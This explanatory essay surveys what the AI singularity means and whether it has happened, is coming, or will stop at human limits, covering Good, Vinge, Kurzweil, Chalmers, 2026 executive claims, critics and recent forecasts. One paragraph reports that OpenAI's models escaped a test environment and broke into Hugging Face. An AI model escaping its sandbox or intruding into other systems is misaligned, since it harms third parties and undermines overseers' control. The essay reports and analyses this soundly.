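# Whether the AI singularity has happened, is coming, or will stop at human limits

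## What "singularity" and "as limited as humans" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) either accelerates uncontrollably or becomes unpredictable to humans. In the best-known version, people build a machine that helps them design a better machine, which is also a better designer, and after enough rounds machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. Some heads of AI companies say that the singularity has already arrived. Other people expect it in the coming decades, and still others expect it never to come, in some cases because they think machines will run into limits much like those of people. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several different events.

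### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In *John von Neumann*, a memorial of the mathematician and computing pioneer, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not continue in its familiar form. This one-sentence remark is about technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines. Later writers often attribute the words to von Neumann, but the phrasing is Ulam's.

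The idea of a self-improving machine has a separate history. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas). The statistician I. J. Good first sketched the argument in 1959 and gave it in full in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most people date to 1965, the copyright year of its volume. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need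 ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's earliest citation for *Singularity* is his column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge wrote there that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was partly complaining as a writer, because a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In 2001 he explained how he differed from von Neumann. Both men expected an unknowable future, but Vinge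 attributed it to technology creating something smarter than a human being.

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium a decade after the *Omni* column, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point where people must discard their old models and "a new reality rules". He considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to it, and thought that without such intelligence the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The four routes he listed were AI, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the human brain. A singularity by Vinge's definition could therefore happen without any machine that is intelligent by itself.

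The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a general audience and changed its meaning again. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. He estimated that this rate was doubling every decade, which would bring about 20,000 years of progress, at the 2001 pace, in the twenty-first century. His singularity is the period when change becomes so fast that it looks like a rupture, although growth rates stay finite and people who merge with their machines could keep up. According to USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, he predicts an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and a billionfold increase in effective intelligence through the merger by 2045. Kurzweil said on the radio programme Science Friday that he was sticking with the 2045 date.

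### Three senses of the word

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and an advocate of Good's version, found among these ideas three schools of thought whose members all used the term "singularity."

The idea of runaway self-improvement comes from Good. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence can lead to better technology, which can improve intelligence further. In the strong form of the idea, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a growing nuclear chain reaction.

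The idea of a prediction horizon is Vinge's. The image comes from black holes. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that at a black hole's centre "our ability to predict the future would break down". Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. But a poor player who cannot predict the computer's next move can still confidently predict that it will win. People might likewise foresee some broad results of superhuman intelligence without knowing the details. Kurzweil rejects the strong form outright and thinks that humans can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

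Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. It holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so people are wrong to expect the future to bring only about as much change as they have seen in the past. The strong form adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive.

The three ideas support each other in their modest forms, but Yudkowsky argued that their strong forms conflict. For example, someone might predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending the historical growth of computer power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the prediction horizon because it depends on knowing what superhuman minds will do. It also leaves out the runaway, since progress should depart from the historical trend and move at machine speed once those minds do the research.

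In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used slightly different categories. He called rapid change with unpredictable consequences the loose sense of the term, and speed and intelligence going to infinity, as in a mathematical singularity, the strict sense. He took Good's intelligence explosion as the core meaning. The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. A year of unusually fast product releases would support accelerating change, but it would be little evidence of an intelligence explosion unless the AI systems themselves were causing the speed-up.

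### Human-level AI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Chalmers defined three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Current usage sets a higher bar for the lowest level. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a system that matches capable people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all of them. AGI is therefore not the same as the singularity, and in the July 2026 newspaper guide *AI singularity explained*, Shivam treats it as a milestone that could come earlier.

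Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps make more capable AI, which then contributes more. The term doesn't imply any particular level of capability. Chalmers noted that in principle the process could begin with a system far below human intelligence, so long as the system could improve itself or design a better successor. RSI could also be narrow. A system might keep getting better at programming and pass that skill on to its successors, while other abilities improved only as far as they depend on programming. Each ability people care about in practice, such as doing science or making weapons, might or might not improve along with programming.

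RSI also doesn't have to speed up. In one of Chalmers's examples, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation improves on the last, but the total gain levels off at about 21%. So someone can accept that AI already helps build AI and still doubt that an explosion will follow.

### The machinery in outline

Most of the current argument is about language models. A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. A program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this many times produces whole essays or working computer code. Many current models also handle images and sound.

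Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and the network predicts each next word. After each prediction, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make the word the author wrote more probable. The network learns grammar and facts without anyone entering them by hand, because they improve its predictions.

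Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may be based on human raters' opinions, or they may come from a program that checks the result, for example by running tests on code or verifying a proof. A score from such a program is called a verifiable reward, and it allows a model to learn from solutions that no person has written.

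An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it act in steps. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or start an experiment. The software runs the command and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. Much AI research is this kind of computer work, so people who expect AI to take over AI research mostly have agents in mind.

Compute is the amount of computation available to AI developers, measured in arithmetic operations. They have to divide it between training new models, running existing ones and testing ideas. A self-improvement loop needs all three, so a shortage of chips or electricity could slow it no matter how capable the researchers are.

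### Four positions on timing

Some people say the singularity has happened. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both said in July 2026 that we are in it. A more cautious position is that it is under way. Shivam reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. Bostrom also compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where people inside may be unable to tell when they have crossed the edge. If he is right, people who use "singularity" to mean the prediction horizon will find it hard to separate these two positions. The difference is easier to state for people who mean a runaway, because they can ask how much of the work of improving AI the machines now do and whether that work speeds up the next round.

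The traditional view is that the singularity will come. Kurzweil predicts a date for it, and Vinge held that if it can happen, it will. Chalmers was more guarded. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and expected superintelligence within decades of it, barring what he called defeaters (disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention).

The remaining position is that the singularity will not come. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the singularity hypothesis but grants that a "nontrivial minority" of contemporary AI researchers and several founders of the field support it. Vinge himself described what a world without a singularity might look like. Nobody would manage to automate the design work needed for further hardware, computer performance would level off in the early 2000s, and people would own very powerful machines in which nothing ever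 woke up. He thought this would seem like a golden age but would also be an end of progress.

People reach this last position for different reasons. A treaty or a war could stop the research. The self-improvement loop could run but produce gains too small to sustain it, in which case machines might still pass humans through ordinary engineering, only more slowly. Or machines could reach a limit near the human level. Only people who give this third reason are making the human-limits claim.

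### Three readings of the human-limits claim

The idea that machines will end up as limited as people is a loose group of arguments that would prove rather different things. It doesn't seem to come from any single author or text.

On one reading of "as limited as humans", machines inherit our limits from human data. Pretraining pushes a network towards what people wrote. A network that did this perfectly would write what a person would have written, mistakes included, so its ability ought to level off near that of the best writers in the training data. Chalmers, writing before the current models existed, calls a method of making intelligence extendible if its makers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain in software may not be extendible, because beyond a certain point a better copy is only a more faithful one. The inheritance argument implies that learning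 from human text is limited in the same way. The argument weakens to the extent that developers train their systems on something other than human text, such as verifiable rewards.

A bolder reading holds that all intelligences share limits, and that these lie close to our own level. Chalmers considered three ways this could be true. Humans might be about as intelligent as any system can be. They might sit on a local peak, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. Or better minds might be possible, but we might be unable to create anything above the human level. He found none of these very plausible at the outset, though he thought them worth recording. All three require a coincidence, because evolution shaped the human brain to fit inside a skull and run on food, and it is hard to see why the limit for every possible mind should fall where that process happened to arrive. The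 local peak requires the least coincidence, since natural selection can get stuck on such peaks, but it would limit only designs that start out near ours.

The remaining reading is that AI will have human-like faults. The argument is that a system that has to cope with many subjects on limited time and memory will take shortcuts, which lead to forgetting, bias and misplaced confidence, as they do in people. This may well be so, but it would not limit the system's ability to human levels. A great physicist has ordinary human failings and still understands far more physics than most of us, and a machine could likewise make human-like mistakes on problems that no human can attempt. The faults would stop runaway self-improvement only if they grew bad enough to spoil the machine's work on its successors.

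Machines surely have limits. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics rule out endless growth in speed and intelligence, but added that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near what physics allows. In some games, humans can reach the limit. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always leads to a draw, and an ordinary adult can learn it, so no machine will ever do better than a careful person. In chess, perfect play is far beyond the best humans, and computers play at a level between the two.

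A limit on how well a machine can think does not limit its speed or the number of copies. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. He doubted that speed could replace quality, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight. But a strict human-limits claim still allows a machine that thinks as well as a capable researcher. Unless the claim also restricts speed and numbers, that machine could think much faster than the researcher and run in a great many copies.

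## The claim that the singularity has already happened

Whether the singularity has already happened depends on which event the speaker means, and most people who make the claim do not say. If they did, theirs should be the easiest of the four positions on timing to check, since nobody would have to wait for the evidence.

Sam Altman has made this claim twice. Altman (2025) opened *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A black hole's event horizon is the boundary past which nothing can escape, and "takeoff" is a common term for the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far above it. Most of the essay makes weaker claims. Altman thought humanity was close to building superintelligence but had not yet done so. As evidence of a takeoff, he said that scientists reported being two or three times more productive with AI, though he gave no measurement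 to support the figure. He added that AI researchers could use the same tools to build better AI. He conceded that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without people, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also mentioned two other feedback loops, in which revenue from AI pays for more data centres to run AI, and robots might one day build the factories that make more robots.

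Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, while people get used to each advance and start to expect it. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. His account is close to Kurzweil's accelerating change, with little of Vinge's unknowable future and only the beginnings of Good's runaway self-improvement.

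Altman left out these qualifications in July 2026, when he said on the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that "this is the moment". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his recollection that ten years earlier he and his colleagues talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to live to see it. Shivam thought the remark was a claim about the word "singularity", since Altman did not announce any new capability.

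Elon Musk had posted "We are in the Singularity" on X three days before the podcast came out. The cognitive scientist Marcus wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Musk was saying similar things as far back as 2017. Musk repeated the claim on 22 November 2026: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". The occasion was an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's model. Mathematicians have tried to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. Other mathematicians were still checking Alpöge's proof when Musk posted. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that the post did not identify the superintelligent model or give specific evidence.

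Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious when he closed Google's annual developer conference in May 2026 by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity". He later explained in an interview for *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026) that he uses the word for "the era that we're in", and that 2026 felt like its beginning because AI agents and coding tools had started to work properly. In June he told an audience at Stanford that people would recognise the foothills in ten years' time (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). So he uses "singularity" to mean a long period whose fastest changes are still to come.

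Other senior people at AI companies put the decisive step in the future. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in May, in *Import AI 458*, that we "might soon" be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving". In his view, models no longer need more intelligence to surpass people in every field. He thought the remaining gaps were specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, according to Raj (2026) in *Superintelligence is arriving*. But Wang expected later models to be the ones that automate AI research and improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

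The fullest argument that the singularity has already begun comes from outside the AI companies. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, argued that AI now produces new knowledge, that people use some of this knowledge to build better AI, and that this loop is what "singularity" always meant. One of his examples is a proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 about matrix multiplication, the basic operation of neural networks. The number of steps needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers grows as a power of their width, and the proof lowered the best proven exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. Independent mathematicians have since written up the proof and extended it.

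This is good evidence for the first half of Bauschard's argument but weaker evidence for the second. The exponent describes how the amount of computation grows for extremely large tables, and the methods behind earlier records were too slow to be useful at the sizes AI developers use. A better exponent doesn't make any model cheaper to train until someone finds a practical method that uses it. Bauschard acknowledged that nobody had independently checked several of his other examples, and said his case rests on the overall pattern. But such a loop is only recursive self-improvement, which could also slow to a stop.

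### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was asked whether the singularity had arrived and answered "No, and nor does Altman" (TechCentral, 2026). Russell cited Altman's recent forecast that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Someone who thinks that is more than a year away can hardly believe that AI already drives its own improvement. This argument counts against the claim that runaway self-improvement has begun, but Altman could answer that he meant the gradual process described in his essay.

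Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, said that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity". He told Popular Science that the singularity would mean machines taking over science and engineering and people no longer being able to keep up. He already sees a small version of this in AI research, where the experts no longer know the state of the art. But experts can fall behind simply because so many people publish in their field, and that would not meet his other requirement, that machines do the research.

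Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, so he went through the definitions himself. People have not merged with computers, he wrote, and they can still switch AI off if they want to. To test Good's definition, he used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* lists tasks such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief that cites no invented cases, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Marcus judged that current AI could do at most two of the ten. He made that count in the summer, and mathematical results from the autumn might persuade someone to raise it. But Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people at every intellectual activity, so even a much higher score would not be enough.

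Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk's November post with examples from the physical world. He wrote that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do. Other users objected that a 17-year-old also has 17 years of experience, and that driverless cars already carry passengers, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun's examples show how uneven the systems' abilities are, but under Good's definition they are a weaker objection than Marcus's list, because that definition covers intellectual work, not driving or handling objects.

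Another reply is that current models do not learn from their work. A language model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, normally stay fixed once people start using it. The model can consult notes from earlier work, but doing the work does not change the weights. Nick Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current systems, but said they go no further because they lack continual learning. He compared using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) gives a similar reason for answering no: AI cannot yet learn while in use or make itself smarter.

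A model with fixed weights can't get more intelligent simply by running, but it can write the training code for the next model, so a loop of improvement through successors is still possible. Good's argument was about machines designing better machines, and it doesn't require any of them to learn after it is built.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, also reject the comparison behind the debate. The Week quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are both climbing. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, there may never be a clear date on which machines overtake us, and Musk's announcement has no definite meaning. A runaway could still happen, because it needs only the abilities that go into AI research, and a system could have those while remaining poor at much else.

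In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that both sides cite. The author James Barrat sees it as proof that AI has slipped from human control, while Marcus and others point out that people had set the task and left off the usual safeguards. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would also involve AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Whether AI has its own goals matters a great deal for safety, but Good's argument does not require it, since machines could improve one another very quickly while pursuing goals that people gave them.

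### Two experts with the same test

TechCentral asked two South African experts whether the singularity has already happened. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at Bridge Capital, said the test is recursive self-improvement. He expects Claude to design and write the next version of Claude, with people overseeing only "at the edges", and he concluded that we are now in the singularity. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, accepted the test. He said it would be an important step if AI began "materially accelerating the creation of better AI", but he would not confidently say that we are already in the singularity.

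Sidley's best evidence was Anthropic's disclosure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But TechCentral observed that writing most of a company's code is different from designing a successor, which also involves choosing the model's architecture and training data, evaluating the result, and making sure it behaves as intended. So Sidley was stating a forecast in the present tense. Rosman's argument is stronger because his condition is about how fast better AI arrives, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure. AI could write nearly all the code and speed up progress only a little if programmers had spent little of their time typing code, or if a shortage of chips was delaying experiments.

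Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have been using tools to make better tools since the days of flint, and in computing since the first compilers (programs that translate human-readable code into machine instructions). He granted that the point where AI does most of the work of improving AI is "slowly arriving". His comparison is a good reason not to count every feedback loop as a singularity. Compilers helped programmers write better compilers for decades without causing runaway progress, because people still had to come up with the improvements.

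### The singularity as the industrial revolution

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the end of 1918. In physics, our past light-cone is all the events that could have affected us by now.

Shalizi went through the features that people usually expect of the singularity and found each of them in that period. Technology grew exponentially, and in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Human life, social organisation and the natural environment changed profoundly. Old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion of humanity and machines. Markets and bureaucracies emerged as vast, inhuman and ever-expanding systems for processing information and controlling behaviour, in which, in his view, even the people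 who make them up are disposable. He called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but the economic historian Brad DeLong has taken it up. DeLong divides the transformation into a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the pattern for what followed. He writes that our ancestors would hardly recognise working life today, even in the oldest professions.

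Shalizi is right that several popular descriptions of the singularity fit the nineteenth century at least as well as 2026. Von Neumann's remark to Ulam, for example, was about technology ending the familiar form of human life, and for most people in industrial countries that has already happened. Anyone who says we are in the singularity because life is changing quickly and nobody knows where it will lead should explain why the age of railways and telegraphs does not count.

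But Shalizi's argument leaves out machine intelligence. Factories made parts for better factories, but people did the inventing, so progress still depended on how many inventors there were and how well they could think. Good proposed that machines would take over the inventing. Vinge's singularity also required greater-than-human intelligence. Shalizi himself wrote that markets and bureaucracies are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". He shows that a transformation can be enormous without an intelligence explosion, but the industrial revolution is not evidence of whether one has occurred or could occur.

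### Whether it is a past event in any sense

If "singularity" means accelerating change, the evidence would be progress that is clearly faster than before, and there is some. Shivam cites figures compiled by Forbes for the time between Anthropic's leading models: 444 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, then 186, then 73, with an average of about 60 in 2026. Release dates are a poor measure of progress, because a company can call a smaller improvement a new model. Even a perfect measure would not give the singularity a date. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it, so feeling that you are at a critical point is not evidence that you are at one. Altman used the same image in his essay, but it weakens his claim that "this is the moment". In this sense we are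 in a period of acceleration, as Hassabis says, but on Shalizi's account the nineteenth century was one too. Kurzweil's own singularity, in which people merge with their machines, has not happened.

The prediction horizon needs a different kind of evidence, namely forecasts that start failing because minds better than ours are shaping events. Surprises alone are not enough, since people have always been bad at predicting technology. One surprise was the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bauschard points out came three months after Anthropic reported a partial result in August 2026 and said plainly that it was not a proof. Other forecasts have held up well. Altman predicted in June 2025 that systems capable of "novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and the matrix multiplication result is a fair example of such an insight. He also said at the time that we were already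 past the event horizon, in which case, on Vinge's view, he should have had little idea of what was coming.

Bostrom points out that someone falling into a black hole may notice nothing at the horizon. This makes it harder to prove that we have not crossed a similar horizon with AI, but it doesn't support Altman's or Musk's claim that we have. If the crossing can't be detected from the inside, they can't have detected it either. Altman's metaphor could also mean that nobody can stop the process any more. The evidence for that would have to be a failed attempt to stop it, and Marcus replies that companies keep going out of greed and could still choose to stop.

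Of the proposed meanings of the singularity, the intelligence explosion is the one that has most clearly not happened. It would require a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work, or at least a series of systems in which each one produced a better successor faster than the last. No such machine exists. A system may have proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician working alongside it, which would be an astonishing achievement, but only in one field. AI now does much of the work of building AI, but people still take part in every round, and nobody has shown that each round of improvement leads to a larger one. Growth without limit, which is the strict mathematical sense of the term, has not happened either. The best-known curve to predict it for 2026 was a projection of human population that failed.

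A runaway that has only started is harder to rule out than a completed one, because its first rounds would look much like ordinary fast progress. Historians might therefore one day date the beginning to 2025 or 2026. Making that case now would require knowing how much AI's own work speeds up AI progress, and whether that speed-up is growing. Rosman told TechCentral that much of the relevant evidence will at first be held by the companies, so outsiders will partly depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

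## The argument that it is only a matter of time

People who think the singularity is bound to come often argue that human intelligence arose naturally from ordinary matter, so people should eventually be able to build it and then improve on it. In 2010 Chalmers turned this idea into an argument with explicit premises, which makes it easier to see how much support each step has.

### Three premises

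Chalmers argued that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and that superintelligence will follow within decades of that. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, a condition he called "absent defeaters". He considered these timescales conservative, since many advocates of the singularity expected human-level AI within decades.

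Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should manage it much faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that outperformed every scientist would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. This avoids some philosophers' objection that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. He took more seriously the possibility that some mental processes are not physical and that nobody can reproduce them. He saw little evidence for this but did not think the matter settled.

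The evolutionary argument also assumes that evolution did not need an enormous amount of luck. We can't infer this from our existence, because any species able to consider the question must already have evolved, however unlikely that was. Still, the first premise looks stronger now than in 2010, when Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), building human-level AI was still far-fetched speculation a decade ago but no longer is.

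The second premise requires that the method that produces human-level AI be extendible, or easy to improve. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction fails this test, because better sex would not make our babies geniuses. Machine learning is more promising, because developers who reach human level with a learning algorithm can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which helps his case. But nearly every method can be improved somewhat, and the premise requires improvements large enough to take a system past the most intelligent human.

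The third premise is a more exact form of Good's argument, in which each machine exceeds its maker by at least as large a ratio as the machine before it did. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, after *n* generations intelligence is 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> times the human level, and it passes 100 times that level in the 49th generation. The thesis therefore only has to hold long enough to reach superintelligence.

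These numbers depend on how one measures intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, for example, the same series of machines would advance by equal steps, and each step would be a smaller percentage than the one before. Chalmers replied that only scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence should count, though few people have clear intuitions about a mind 100 times as intelligent as a person. He also showed that the argument works with a narrower ability than general intelligence, such as programming, as long as better programmers can build still better programmers.

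Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing's mind was not very different from an average person's, yet Turing helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This shows that a small difference in ability can make a large difference in results, but not that the next small difference will matter as much once earlier designers have made the easiest discoveries. Thorstad criticizes this step, and in *Against the singularity hypothesis* he takes the hypothesis to require accelerating growth that leads to a break in human history. Superintelligence could also arrive slowly, so showing that it will arrive is not enough to establish an explosion. Chalmers's further reason to expect an explosion is that the machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain, which should shorten the later steps.

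### What counts as a defeater

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained, in a piece for the technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers had refused to define his levels of AI and had hedged every premise with "absent defeaters". In the written version, Chalmers does define the levels. He also restricts defeaters to things that stop people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. Without that restriction, the argument would amount only to the claim that the singularity will come unless something prevents it.

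Under this restriction, the argument can fail even if there are no defeaters. A limit near the human level, or gains that shrink with each generation, would make one of Chalmers's premises false. He called these structural obstacles and considered shrinking gains the most serious. A shortage of resources is harder to classify, since it might prevent machines from using an ability they have or from gaining it at all. He noted that most feedback loops in nature end because they run out of something, such as energy, but he expected there to be enough energy for many generations of machines.

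Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might not want to build the machines, or governments might stop them. A machine might also decline to build a successor, because its designers made it that way or because it concluded that a successor would be against its interests. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agreed that disinclination was the most likely defeater, though he didn't think it very likely. He wondered whether a singularity was already unavoidable, and compared humanity to a spaceship that could in principle escape a nearby black hole but whose engines are too weak.

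### From possible to inevitable

Vinge claimed that the singularity will happen if it can, because nobody would hold back. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that bans it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. When Chalmers discussed the singularity at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not prevent AI that could lead to one, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

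Competition is a good reason to expect people will keep trying. But it can't make a method work if the method has stopped giving useful results, and it makes some disasters, such as war, more likely. It also pushes companies towards whatever is profitable next, which may not lead to superintelligence.

Having plenty of time does not make a possible event certain either. Suppose the chance of a singularity is 2% in each year that it hasn't already happened. After a century, the total chance is about 87%, and it keeps approaching certainty. But if the yearly chance starts at 2% and halves every decade, because research is running out of ideas or money, the total chance never gets much above a quarter. The claim that a singularity is only a matter of time depends on something like the first case, and the possibility of a singularity is no evidence for that.

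Without a date, the claim also can't be refuted. Someone who made it in 1966 could repeat it today, and sixty years without a singularity would not count against it. They might still be right, but the claim doesn't help anyone decide whether to prepare for next year or the next millennium. Supporters could make it testable by adding a deadline, or a condition such as "within two years of AI taking over AI research". Chalmers's "within centuries" is a deadline, although nobody alive now is likely to see it pass.

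### The record of dated predictions

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, partly by extending trends in computer hardware. He later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing the date. Neither prediction came true. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising such machines for thirty years, so he gave a specific range, 2005 to 2030, that people could hold him to. That range ends in four years, and Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, have not arrived either.

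None of these well-known predictions has yet come true, and two were wrong. This is a tiny sample, but Chalmers found that throughout the history of AI, pioneers of one method after another made optimistic forecasts that ended in disappointment. He also thought hardware trends were a poor guide because the main difficulty was software. The failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, though they are weak evidence about whether the event will ever happen.

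Forecasters have also underestimated progress. The AI Futures Project, a group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has recently revised its dates in both directions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents take over coding and AI research by 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion. By January 2026 progress seemed slower, and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

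Progress then beat the revised forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By July, a preliminary update had raised the 65% figure to about 75%, which still left progress slower than in the original scenario.

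### Current forecasts

In the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

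They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. By the group's calculation, that puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not be surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so the new date depends on a very uncertain number. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions. Their title says that the intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027. That is a bolder claim than predicting a superhuman AI researcher, because it also requires the researcher's improvements to keep leading to further ones.

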